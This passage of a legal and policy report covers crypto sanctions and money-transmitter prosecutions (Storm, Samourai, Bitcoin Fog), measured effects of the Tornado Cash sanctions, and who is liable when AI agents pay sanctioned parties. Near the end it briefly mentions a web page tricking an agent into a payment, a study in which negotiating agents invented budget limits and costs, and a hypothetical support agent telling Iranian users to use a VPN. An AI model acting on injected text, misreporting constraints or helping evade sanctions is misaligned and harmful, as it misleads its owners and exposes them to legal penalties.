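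Failla had already ruled for the government in 2024 that section 1960 does not require control of the money. Prosecutors had argued in their brief that a frying pan transfers heat to food without controlling the heat. It does, but the maker of the pan is not in the business of transferring heat. The evidence that Storm paid for infrastructure and profited from the service is a much stronger argument, because it suggests that he ran a business and did not just make a tool.

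FinCEN's 2019 guidance makes a similar distinction. Under it, someone who merely supplies anonymising software is not a money transmitter, but someone who accepts crypto and passes it on in a way that hides its source is. Tornado Cash fits neither description neatly, because its founders did more than supply software but never accepted anyone's crypto.

The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Failla, read section 1960 broadly in 2026. Mustafa Goklu had exchanged bitcoin for cash in person, including about $130,000 with an undercover agent, and kept doing so after hearing that the bitcoin came from drug trafficking. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the funds had moved to another location, even though the exchange took place entirely inside Goklu's car, because they went from a crypto wallet into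 the physical world as cash. The ruling makes it harder to argue that "transmitting" has a narrow meaning. But Goklu received his customers' bitcoin himself, so his case doesn't settle whether a person can transmit money that he never holds.

Storm's lawyers found a more helpful precedent in copyright law. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Cox, a large internet provider, was not liable for its customers' illegal acts merely because it knew about them. According to Index.vn's *DOJ Rejects Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm's Argument to Dismiss the Case*, they relied on this ruling and the Justice Department rejected the comparison. The comparison has some force, because in both cases a provider kept serving people it knew were breaking the law. But Cox faced a civil claim under a judge-made doctrine, whereas Congress made knowledge the test in section 1960.

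Failla heard argument on the acquittal motion in April 2026, with no known ruling as of early December. The government has asked to retry Storm on the laundering and sanctions counts, and the retrial is due to begin on 26 April 2027. Each of those counts carries a maximum sentence four times that of the count he was convicted on.

### The other convictions

| Defendant | What he did | Held users' money | Convicted of | Sentence |
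|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgil Griffith | Gave a talk in North Korea | No | Sanctions conspiracy (plea, 2021) | 63 months |
| Roman Sterlingov | Ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog | Yes | Laundering and unlicensed money transmitting (jury, 2024) | 12½ years |
| Alexey Pertsev | Co-founded Tornado Cash | No | Money laundering (Dutch court, 2024) | 64 months |
| Keonne Rodriguez | Ran Samourai Wallet | No | Section 1960 conspiracy (plea, 2025) | 5 years |
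| William Hill | Ran Samourai Wallet | No | Section 1960 conspiracy (plea, 2025) | 4 years |
| Roman Storm | Co-founded Tornado Cash | No | Section 1960 conspiracy (jury, 2025) | None yet |

The Samourai case is the closest to Storm's. Samourai was a non-custodial bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixing service, for which the company charged a fee. Users kept their own keys, but the company's server combined payments from groups of users, which made it hard to tell whose money was whose. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, the service depended on a server that Rodriguez and Hill could have switched off.

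Rodriguez and Hill's own statements hurt them badly. Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin" in a private message, and Hill had recommended the service on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty bitcoin. The indictment also cited social media posts implying that Samourai could help Russian oligarchs evade sanctions.

In May 2025, Samourai's lawyers revealed that FinCEN staff had told prosecutors, months before the indictment, that the company probably did not need to register because it never took custody of users' crypto. This undermined the part of the section 1960 charge based on failure to register, and prosecutors dropped it. It did not help against the part based on knowingly moving criminal money, and both founders pleaded guilty to conspiracy on that part in July 2025.

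The pleas leave the question of control open. Rodriguez and Hill each faced up to 25 years with the laundering charge included, and pleading guilty capped their sentences at five years, so even a defendant with a good legal argument might take that offer.

Bitcoin Fog was a simpler case because it was custodial. Customers sent it their bitcoin, and it sent different bitcoin back. It processed close to $336 million, including $78 million related to darknet markets, according to government figures reported in The Rage. The Department of Justice lists "sting" money laundering among Sterlingov's convictions, meaning that undercover agents supplied the money and presented it as criminal. Sterlingov denied running the service, so his trial was mostly about whether he was the operator. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog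 Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the opinion dealt with whether Washington was the right place to try him and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was reliable. Neither question helps decide the case of a developer who put his name on the software and never held the money.

Griffith worked on Ethereum, but his crime was advising a North Korean audience, so prosecutors didn't need to argue that he was liable for how people used software. The government never suggested that Ethereum's developers were responsible for how North Korea used it. Wilfulness was also much easier to show than in Storm's case. The State Department had refused Griffith permission to travel to North Korea, and he went anyway. He had also messaged an acquaintance that the North Koreans were probably interested in crypto to avoid sanctions.

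The Dutch case against Pertsev went furthest. In May 2024, a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion. Under Dutch law, a person acts intentionally if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result, a lower standard than American prosecutors had to meet. The judges also counted the design of Tornado Cash against him, reasoning that the mixer worked as its founders had built it and that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so.

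On this reasoning, giving up control is no excuse, because the developer chose to give it up. A company that published an AI agent's code and model with no means of stopping misuse would face more legal risk under this judgment than under any of the American ones. But a trial court's judgment is not strong authority in other countries, and the case involved more than publishing code. Pertsev left custody with an electronic tag in February 2025 to prepare his appeal. Willkie (2025) reported in August that the American case against Semenov was ongoing.

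### "Writing code is not a crime"

Prosecutors mostly agree with developers and their supporters that writing code is not a crime. In August 2025, fifteen days after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a crypto audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". The two sides disagree about how much more a developer must do to be criminally liable.

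Developers point out that the extra things Storm did are ordinary. Many people who write open-source software also run a website for it, pay for servers and hope to make money. They also can't avoid learning about misuse, because thefts on a public blockchain are visible to everyone and reporters write about them. A telephone company also knows generally that criminals make calls. If knowledge is enough for criminal liability, a developer could become a criminal by reading the news and keeping his website running.

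Prosecutors can fairly reply that none of these defendants was in the position of a telephone company. Storm knew about specific thefts, some of them enormous, and kept running a service that was especially useful to thieves. Rodriguez and Hill sought out such customers. Someone who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty without ever handling the money.

The prosecutors' reply is stronger against Samourai than against Storm. Hill's forum post invited criminals to use Samourai, which no ordinary software company needs to do. The case against Storm depends much more on what he failed to do after he learned about the thefts. He could do little about the pools, but he could have taken the website down or at least stopped promoting the service.

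After the verdict, WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) advised companies to document that they do not control users' assets, and also to monitor for signs of criminal use and record how they respond. Each suggestion makes sense separately, but a company that follows both may end up with records proving that it knew about crimes and could not stop them. Monitoring is much safer for a company that can act on what it finds. Most companies that host AI agents can do so by closing a customer's account.

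### What the Justice Department promised and what it did

In April 2025, before Storm's trial, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo telling prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to impose regulation on digital assets. Cohen, Wible and colleagues, in *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*, quote his view that regulators should do this work "outside the punitive criminal justice framework". Prosecutors could no longer charge a failure to get a licence or register unless the defendant knew about the requirement and wilfully ignored it. The memo did not address the part of section 1960 that covers knowingly moving criminal money.

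Galeotti said in his August speech that the department would decline new charges under this part against developers whose software is "truly decentralized", only automates transactions between users, and gives no third party custody or control of users' assets. He added that other charges might still be appropriate if there was criminal intent, and that the department would look at everything a person did, not only the software.

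The memo had some effect. Prosecutors in New Jersey agreed to drop a case that rested on failure to register, though they did not explain why. New York prosecutors dropped the registration charges against Storm, Rodriguez and Hill, but they took Storm to trial on the remaining charges after Blanche's office reviewed the case and found it consistent with the memo.

The department remained tough after Galeotti's speech. In November 2025 Rodriguez received the maximum sentence for his offence, and prosecutors opposed Storm's request for acquittal. In December a peer-to-peer crypto exchange pleaded guilty to conspiring, among other things, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, according to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Exchange Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* (2025). In 2026 the department asked to retry Storm.

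None of this broke Galeotti's promise, which covered only new charges under one part of one statute. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* concluded on the day of the speech that it changed very little, which has proved fairly accurate. Raymond and Akbari had made a similar prediction in July, noting that the department had long brought charges over knowingly moving criminal money and that sanctions evasion often came up even in its registration cases. Their law firm had filed a brief supporting Storm, so they had no obvious reason to understate how much the policy helped defendants.

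A future Justice Department would also have an easy justification for withdrawing the memo. Johnson and Shaw (2025), in *Top DOJ Official Todd Blanche Shut Down Crypto Enforcement While Holding Crypto*, found that Blanche still owned more than $150,000 in crypto investments when he issued it, although he had promised to sell them. Experts told Johnson and Shaw that this violated the federal conflict-of-interest law.

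### Should control of the money be the test?

Crypto companies want Congress to write a clearer rule, and two bills would base it on control of customers' funds. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would stop governments from treating developers and service providers as money transmitters unless they control their users' crypto, which roughly means they can move it without anyone else's approval. The Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act would add a control requirement to section 1960.

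A rule like this has advantages. A developer can usually tell in advance whether he can move his users' money, but not what a jury will think he knew. The rule would also remove the penalty for finding out about misuse. It resembles the approach FinCEN staff took when prosecutors asked them about Samourai.

The argument that existing law already works this way is less convincing. The DeFi Education Fund describes a paper claiming that section 1960 requires proof that a business both obtained and gave up control over the money. But the paper also says that Congress may need to amend the statute to make this clear, which weakens the claim.

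The main objection is that the test would protect people who knowingly serve criminals, as long as they design their service so that they don't control customers' money. If section 1960 had required control, Storm, Rodriguez and Hill would have had a strong defence to the charge on which they were convicted, but Sterlingov would not, because he held his customers' bitcoin. Like the Tornado Cash ruling, the test would therefore reward developers for building services they can't stop. In January 2026 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee both objected to including such a provision in a larger crypto bill, arguing that it would weaken prosecutions under section 1960.

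Supporters can point out that the laundering and sanctions laws would still apply to anyone who means to help criminals, so neither bill would protect Storm from the charges he faces at his retrial. But his first jury could not agree on those charges, which gives prosecutors reason to doubt that such charges are an adequate substitute.

Control can also be partial. Some wallet companies hold one of several keys and can block a payment but not make one. An AI agent's signing layer might let the agent spend up to $200 without asking and require the user's approval above that. A company that runs such a layer could arguably control the small payments but not the large ones.

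In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, a broad crypto regulation bill that included a version of the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act. The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026, and Law360's *White House Crypto Aide Exits Role* still described it as stalled when the administration's crypto adviser left in October. The bill covers so much else that its failure is weak evidence of what senators think about developers.

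For now, developers who never hold their users' money depend on the Justice Department's charging policy for protection from prosecution. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a section 1960 case, so the administration that takes office in January 2029 could charge a developer for something done in December 2026. The policy offers AI companies even less protection, because Galeotti's promise covers software that only automates transactions between users, and an agent that browses, chooses a seller and pays does much more than that.

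## Did enforcement change what companies and users did?

Most of the good evidence on the effects of crypto enforcement concerns one service, Tornado Cash. Every payment into and out of its pools is on a public ledger, and OFAC designated it on 8 August 2022, so researchers can compare activity before and after that date. By contrast, companies that add sanctions checks and developers who drop projects for fear of prosecution often leave no public record of the decision.

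### Fewer users, but large pools

In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) counted deposits and withdrawals in the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell 74 percent after the designation, from 1,184 to 307. Withdrawals fell 69 percent, and the number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three quarters. The TORN token's value peaked the day before the announcement and dropped about 60 percent within days, which suggests that few people saw the designation coming.

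Other researchers put the fall at between 71 and 97 percent, depending on what they counted and for how long. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that daily deposits fell 83 percent over roughly the first eight weeks. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), an analysis from Cambridge's business school, reports that daily transactions in the main pools fell 97 percent. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (2025) reports that the value of deposits fell 71 percent over 957 days, about as long as the designation lasted.

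These numbers reflect more than the designation itself, because within days Dutch authorities arrested a developer in Amsterdam, the main website went down and infrastructure companies cut off access. Wu and Bear also note that mixer use had already peaked in April 2022. Comparing Tornado Cash with a similar service that the sanctions didn't affect would help, but the fear spread to its competitors too. Even so, it's hard to think of another explanation for such a large and sudden drop.

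The effect on privacy is less clear. A larger pool hides each user better, and Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools refilled after an initial rush of withdrawals. Every pool except the largest, which takes 100 ether at a time, held more on average after the designation than before. Wu and Bear also found that deposits kept exceeding withdrawals.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the designation, lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months, and were still shrinking in June 2025. But the paper's own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that the pools still held about 148,000 ether that month. The New York and Cambridge findings are more believable on this point.

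The sanctions seem to have driven many ordinary users away from Tornado Cash while leaving it useful to thieves. Wu and Bear found that before the sanctions, about 14 percent of depositors had received their crypto from an exchange, compared with under 3 percent afterwards. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* found that attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents. The sanctions may also have hindered thieves, since Wu and Bear report that by 2025 the most sophisticated of them had largely moved to other methods.

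Lifting the sanctions on Tornado Cash did not bring users back, at least at first. Cristodaro and colleagues followed activity on three blockchains until 19 June 2025, three months after the delisting, and saw no clear rebound on any of them. By then many users had moved to Railgun, a service that checks deposits against lists of tainted funds. Railgun handled 70 percent of transactions among the main Ethereum privacy services in 2025, compared with 25 percent for Tornado Cash.

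### Who left the transactions out?

Even a willing user needs someone to add the payment to the blockchain. Ethereum adds a block, or batch of transactions, every few seconds. Since September 2022, specialised companies called builders have assembled most blocks. Builders send their blocks to relays, which check them and offer them to a proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add one. The proposer usually picks the block that pays best without seeing its contents. Builders can leave out payments involving listed addresses, and relays can refuse blocks that contain such payments.

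Many did. Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets* reported that milestone two months after the designation. Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend* put the share at about 70 percent, down from a peak of 79 percent. It had dropped below a third by March 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Latest Ethereum Blocks Suggest Validators Are Reversing Censorship* (2023), and later reached 27 percent, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. In August 2026, relays that the tracking site MEV Watch classes as filtering made about 39 percent of deliveries, according to the site.

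Counts of this kind mostly record whether a block came through a filtering relay, but a block from a neutral relay may still come from a builder who leaves out listed addresses.

Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose between September 2022 and December 2023, so the network as a whole never excluded the service. But in late August 2023, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including these transactions. After that, one company, Titan Builder, processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the big builders handled.

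The researchers attribute the change to the Texas district court's ruling of 17 August, which upheld the designation. Several large builders switched at about the same time, which supports this explanation. The statistical evidence is weaker, because the drop across all builders after the ruling is only marginally significant. The drop becomes much larger without Titan and another builder, but those two processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, so removing them was bound to make it look bigger. Prosecutors also charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov that month, which could have alarmed builders more than a civil ruling.

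When most builders excluded sanctioned payments, those payments took longer but still went through. Earlier research cited by Brownworth and colleagues found delays of seconds. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to filter still let some listed transactions through, though far fewer than other relays did. Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, likewise concluded that partial enforcement cannot remove sanctioned transactions from the network. A payment will go through as long as one builder accepts it and proposers accept that builder's blocks.

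Proposers seem to have accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions for reasons other than money. These blocks paid 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees, yet the two largest proposers, with about 40 percent of blocks between them, kept adding them. According to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the New York researchers, individual proposers hardly changed their stance over time. The researchers take this as a sign that large proposers value resistance to censorship, but a proposer who never changed the default settings would also behave consistently.

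The delisting has made it hard to study whether block proposers exclude sanctioned addresses. *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026) tried to check this for certain proposers but found no pending transactions involving sanctioned addresses.

### What OFAC required and what companies chose

Some of these reactions went further than the law did.

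| What companies did | Did OFAC's rules require it? |
|---|---|
| American exchanges refused transfers to the listed pools | Yes, while the designation lasted |
| GitHub removed the code | Not for publishing the code, as OFAC later explained |
| Websites blocked people who had received unsolicited funds from the pools | No |
| Builders and relays left out Tornado Cash transactions | Unclear |
| Companies blocked everyone in Iran | Yes, for most services |
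| Companies left countries that were not under embargo | No |

GitHub may have had to close accounts that belonged to Tornado Cash, because American companies cannot provide services to a listed organisation. But it also removed code that other people were free to post, which was a precaution.

The response to the payments that strangers sent to celebrities is a clearer example of excess. According to TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*, the senders wanted to show how the designation could put innocent recipients in breach of sanctions. Some trading platforms said they banned any address that had received money from the pools, whether through a prank or a withdrawal, although the recipients were not on the SDN list.

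Builders and relays had a harder decision because OFAC had not explained whether adding a stranger's transaction to a block counted as dealing with a listed party. Many were also outside the United States. Brownworth and colleagues therefore describe builders as "cooperative" rather than compliant.

Companies can also keep country bans after the law stops requiring them. OFAC ended its Syria programme in 2025, so a company that still rejects every customer in Syria is generally going beyond what OFAC requires. After OFAC delisted Tornado Cash, the consultancy K2 Integrity advised in *The Tornado Cash Delisting and Sanctions Compliance Implications for Crypto* that companies would have to weigh the remaining risks themselves.

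Stablecoin issuers, many of which can freeze tokens in a customer's wallet, also freeze many wallets that are not on OFAC's list. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) found no matching public OFAC listing for more than 94 percent of the freezes in its data. Some of these freezes may have followed thefts or police requests, so they may not all reflect excessive caution about sanctions.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to be too cautious. Accepting a forbidden payment can lead to a penalty many times its value, while turning away a lawful customer usually costs only that customer's fees. People can do little when a company wrongly blocks them.

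### Did less money reach listed parties?

*Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) followed the Bitcoin addresses of 43 people and companies on the SDN list until February 2024. After OFAC listed them, 21 stopped receiving money at those addresses and 25 stopped sending it. The researchers conclude that sanctions worked on about half.

This summary makes the sanctions look less effective than the amounts of money do. The study counts a party as active even after one tiny payment, which a stranger could have sent. Parties listed for malicious cyber activity moved about $8.3 billion through their addresses before OFAC listed them and about $3 million afterwards. For drug traffickers, the amount fell from $120 million to $8 million. A listing clearly discourages use of the listed address, but this doesn't show that the owner lost access to crypto,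 because the study covers only listed addresses and would miss anyone who opened a new wallet.

Some exchanges in the study were evidently still handling the listed parties' money, which suggests that screening was incomplete. The researchers could identify only about 8 percent of the addresses that the listed parties dealt with directly. Of those, 97 percent belonged to exchanges, though exchanges are easier to identify than private wallets.

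Estimates for the whole market come mostly from analytics companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which sell screening tools and so benefit when the problem looks large. Zola and colleagues report that Chainalysis put all illicit crypto transactions at nearly $40 billion in 2022 and over $24 billion in 2023, or less than half a percent of blockchain transaction volume.

Totals for sanctioned parties alone are even harder to use as a test of enforcement, because they include all the money that flows to a newly listed service. Suppose an exchange handles $10 billion a year, including $100 million that belongs to criminals. Once OFAC lists the exchange, the estimate can rise by the full $10 billion, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. This affects the 2025 and 2026 totals because OFAC listed several large exchanges in those years, including Nobitex. Many of Nobitex's customers were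 presumably ordinary Iranians, but their payments now count as money reaching a sanctioned party. A higher total may mean that OFAC has listed more services, that evasion has grown, or both.

### Would companies have screened anyway?

OFAC clearly changed the companies it investigated, some of which added controls only after a subpoena. The effect on companies OFAC never contacted is much harder to establish. Screening became more common as the settlements mounted, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

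Banks and other financial institutions were one source of pressure. In 2018, two years before OFAC's settlement with BitGo, Binance's compliance chief lied to one of them about IP blocking, which suggests that the institution cared about the answer. State regulators look at the controls of the crypto businesses they license, and investors have good reason to ask about those controls before buying a stake. FinCEN's proposed rules on mixers and non-custodial wallets, since withdrawn, may have added to the pressure.

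These pressures partly overlap with OFAC's. A bank asks a crypto exchange about Iran partly because the bank is strictly liable for payments it processes. If the exchange then adds a location check to keep its bank account, sanctions law has had an effect even though OFAC never contacted the exchange. To measure OFAC's own contribution, researchers would need to know when many companies adopted each control, including companies with no bank account or licence to protect. Companies rarely publish this.

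### Were developers deterred?

Researchers mostly have to infer the effect on developers, because they can count transactions but not the programs that developers never wrote. Some developers kept building privacy tools and added screening. Railgun began screening deposits in May 2023, and its share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network rose from 13 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025. Privacy Pools, which lets users prove when they withdraw that their money came from a screened group of deposits, launched in March 2025.

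This suggests that enforcement changed what developers built rather than simply making them stop. But they had a commercial reason to add screening, since users wanted to be able to show exchanges that their money was clean. The figures also leave out anyone who abandoned a project, moved abroad or began working anonymously. Open-source contribution records might reveal some of these people, but it would still be hard to tell whether they were reacting to OFAC or to the arrests of Pertsev and Storm.

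## Who would answer if an AI agent paid a sanctioned party?

By early December 2026, OFAC had issued no known guidance on payments by AI agents and had brought no known case over one, but its existing rules cover these payments. A US person may not pay a blocked person by cheque, wire or crypto, and the ban does not exempt payments that software chooses.

OFAC's recent actions involving AI have mostly targeted people who use it to evade sanctions. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor et al., 2026) describes schemes in which North Korean workers used AI tools and stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. In March 2026, OFAC designated eight people and companies that helped run the schemes. The same tools could produce a convincing website for a sanctioned seller, which could easily fool an AI agent that shops online.

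### How agents pay

An agent that pays in crypto typically spends stablecoins from a wallet its owner has funded. Coinbase offers such wallets and keeps the private keys in its own systems, so the agent can request a payment but never sees the key and can't be tricked into revealing it. The owner can cap each payment and the total for each session, according to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes a similar product that also lets owners list the addresses an agent may or may not pay. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced wallets that let an agent spend up to a cap without asking each time.

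Many of these wallets support x402, a protocol that Coinbase developed so that software can pay for things on the web. A purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent asks a server for some data.
2. The server replies with the web's standard "payment required" code, 402, along with a price and a crypto address.
3. The agent's software checks the price against the owner's limits and asks the signing layer to sign a payment.
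4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server, or a payment service working for it, checks the payment, submits it to the blockchain and sends the data.

PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that agents increasingly use crypto to buy digital services. Nobody has to open an account, and Circle's version can handle payments of less than a cent.

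In an ordinary company, a clerk would see the seller's name, a manager might approve the invoice, and a bank would screen the payment. An AI agent may have only the seller's wallet address. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* points out that the sender initiates the payment in crypto, unlike with cards, so once the signing layer has signed a payment, there may be nobody left to refuse it.

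Coinbase and Circle say they screen every transfer and block forbidden ones before they reach the blockchain. But screening can only catch addresses already linked to a sanctioned party, and a sanctioned seller can create a new address.

A company that holds customers' crypto may have to freeze the money as well as decline the transfer. OFAC says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that a bank should block the funds when a customer tells it to wire money to a blocked person. If the same rule applies to crypto companies, an agent could get its owner's money frozen merely by proposing a payment. OFAC distinguishes an instruction to pay from an inquiry about paying, but it has not explained which of these an agent's proposal would be.

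### Why the software's consent does not matter

American contract law already has a term for software that acts alone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting or answering a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Such a program can bind its user to a contract, even if no human looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule.

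The name is confusing because an agent in the usual legal sense is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and software cannot agree to anything. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the drafters of the model law meant a tool through which the user acts. If the shop's purchasing agent is a tool, the shop itself made the payment, even though the software never agreed to represent it.

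Lawmakers wrote these statutes for predictable programs, and Cahill knows of no court that has squarely applied them to an AI agent that chooses its own steps. It is also unclear how the statutes apply when one agent starts others that its owner never authorised. This uncertainty matters more for contracts than for sanctions, because OFAC can penalise a payment whether or not anyone made a valid contract. Cahill advises deployers to assume they could bear all the consequences of what their agents do.

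In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that autonomy should increase the deployer's responsibility. In contract and tort law, someone who gives an agent broad discretion generally bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Gervais and Nay also had AI agents negotiate with each other, and the agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. A company that has read such results can hardly claim that its agent's surprising behaviour was unforeseeable.

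*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a California statute that stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not govern OFAC penalties, and it leaves other defences in place.

Consumer protections would not help much. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the model law lets individuals cancel an automated purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. But cancelling the contract does not recover crypto from a sanctioned seller or undo the violation, which happened when the money moved.

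### Control, knowledge and benefit

Lawyers at the same firm, two of them former federal prosecutors, have made the most detailed attempt to work out who would be liable. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) imagine that an American company's agent had paid two real wallets linked to Iran's central bank. OFAC added the wallets' addresses to the SDN list after the stablecoin issuer Tether and US law enforcement had frozen about $344 million in them.

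They expect the authorities to look at three things. Control covers who funded the wallet, set the agent's permissions, ran the signing layer and could have blocked the payment. Knowledge covers who had, or could have had, screening results, IP addresses, customer details or other warning signs. Benefit covers who gained from the payment or from running the agent. Applied to the shop that bought product photographs, the test gives roughly these results:

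| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (deployer) | Funds the wallet, sets the task and limits | May have the agent's logs | Gets the photographs |
| Wallet or signing provider | Can refuse to sign | Has address data and screening results | Usually a fee |
| Stablecoin issuer | Can often freeze tokens | Can see transfers on the public ledger | Earns income from its reserves |
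| Author of unchangeable payment code | None after release | Little beyond the public ledger | Often none |

Enzer and colleagues consider the deployer most likely to be held liable. Wallet and signing providers come next, especially if they hold keys, enforce payment rules or fail to screen for sanctioned parties. Stablecoin issuers could be liable where they can freeze tokens or blacklist addresses. Developers of payment code that nobody can change face the least risk.

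The rule that FinCEN and OFAC proposed in April 2026 could move issuers up the ranking. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Calls for Programmable Financial Enforcement Across Crypto*, the rule would require issuers to be able to freeze, block and reject transactions, and would extend their liability to some dealings in which they don't directly participate.

This test helps guess whom OFAC would pursue and how severely, since control and knowledge were central to the cases against the crypto exchanges. It does not limit strict liability.

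OFAC's record also gives some reason to doubt the lawyers' ranking when the deployer is small. OFAC pursued Binance for matching Americans with traders in Iran, but it has brought no known case against the Americans. A shop with one purchasing agent is more like those users than like Binance. Its wallet provider has better data, can refuse payments for thousands of customers at once, and is a more worthwhile target. The ranking is much more convincing for a large company that runs its own signing layer.

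The ranking also has no separate place for the developer of the AI model. A developer that hosts its model has some of all three factors, because it can close a customer's account, receives the text the agent reads and earns a fee for each request. A developer that only publishes the model file has almost none of them. The four cases below show how much this difference matters.

### A purchasing agent pays a blocked wallet

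The shop's civil liability is as certain as anything in this area, and OFAC's Binance settlement suggests that blaming the software would not help. For a single $200 payment, OFAC would probably close the case privately or send a cautionary letter rather than penalise the shop, but the risk of a penalty grows if the payments continue.

The wallet provider is more exposed to liability if it signs with keys it holds, because it has then arguably processed the payment, as OFAC argued against BitGo. If the address was already on the SDN list and the provider had promised to screen for it, OFAC would have more reason to blame the provider than the shop. The promise would not remove the shop's liability, just as Bittrex remained responsible for what its screening vendor missed.

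The model's developer faces much less legal risk because it served a lawful American customer and never handled the money. OFAC could argue that the developer caused the shop's violation, but it is not known to have used this argument against the supplier of a general-purpose tool.

OFAC would have a stronger case against a developer that also runs the checkout. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that OpenAI has added purchasing to its chatbot and that Amazon has an agent that buys from other merchants on users' behalf. A company that helps choose the sellers and passes on the payments looks more like BitPay or Binance than like a company that only makes software.

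The case is harder if a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a listed group. This looks like theft, and OFAC has no known case against a theft victim for losing money to a sanctioned thief. But OFAC has warned that ransomware victims who pay a listed group can face penalties, even though they pay under duress. The shop's own signing layer approved the payment within limits the shop had set, so a lawyer could compare it to either theft or a ransomware payment.

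### A hosted agent serves a user in Iran

Suppose a user tells an agent hosted by an American company that he is in Isfahan, Iran, and asks it to find a supplier and pay a deposit. The closest precedent is Exodus, which paid a settlement after its help desk answered users who had said they were in Iran. The host would be doing more than Exodus did, because its agent carries out the work. It would almost certainly be liable for providing an unlicensed service, and the exemption for information is unlikely to cover such tailored work.

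OFAC's standing permission for internet communication tools could cover part of what an agent does, since it includes services such as chat, web browsing and automated translation. An agent that only translated the user's emails might qualify, but finding and paying a supplier would not. A company that wanted special permission would be unlikely to get it. OFAC's September notice, *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026), announced that the agency would deny most Iran-related licence applications by default.

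The same notice called Iran enforcement "a top priority" and announced a $1,427,230 settlement with an individual who had advised a leading Iranian software company. That person had also received Iranian dividends and bought property in Iran, so the advice alone may not explain the amount. But the settlement shows that OFAC is still pursuing people who supply services to Iran without handling anyone else's money.

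The user's own words matter because his location might otherwise be hard to find. If he runs his agent on a rented server in Frankfurt, the host sees a German IP address. Cahill notes that when software visits a website, it is unclear whether the site should check the location of the deployer, the signer or the server. All seven sets of website terms that Cahill surveyed had users promise that they were not in an embargoed place, but an agent can accept those terms without its owner reading them. Exodus had similar terms, and they did not protect it.

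A second company is often involved. Suppose the host is German and builds its agent on an American developer's model, so every request from Isfahan passes through the developer's servers. The German company could be liable for causing the American developer to supply a service to Iran.

The American developer has a better defence than the host in this arrangement. The Iran regulations forbid a US person from supplying a customer in a third country if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the goods or services are meant specifically for Iran. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld most of OFAC's findings against Epsilon Electronics, a California company that had shipped car stereos to a Dubai distributor. The court held that OFAC did not have to prove the stereos reached Iran, because Epsilon had reason to know the distributor sold there. A developer whose German customer serves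 mostly Germans is in a much stronger position than Epsilon. The developer's position would be weaker if the customer's website advertised to Iranians.

### A support agent recommends a VPN

A wallet company could replace its help desk with an AI agent. If users in Iran complained that a partner exchange had blocked them, the agent might tell them to try a VPN, as Exodus's staff did.

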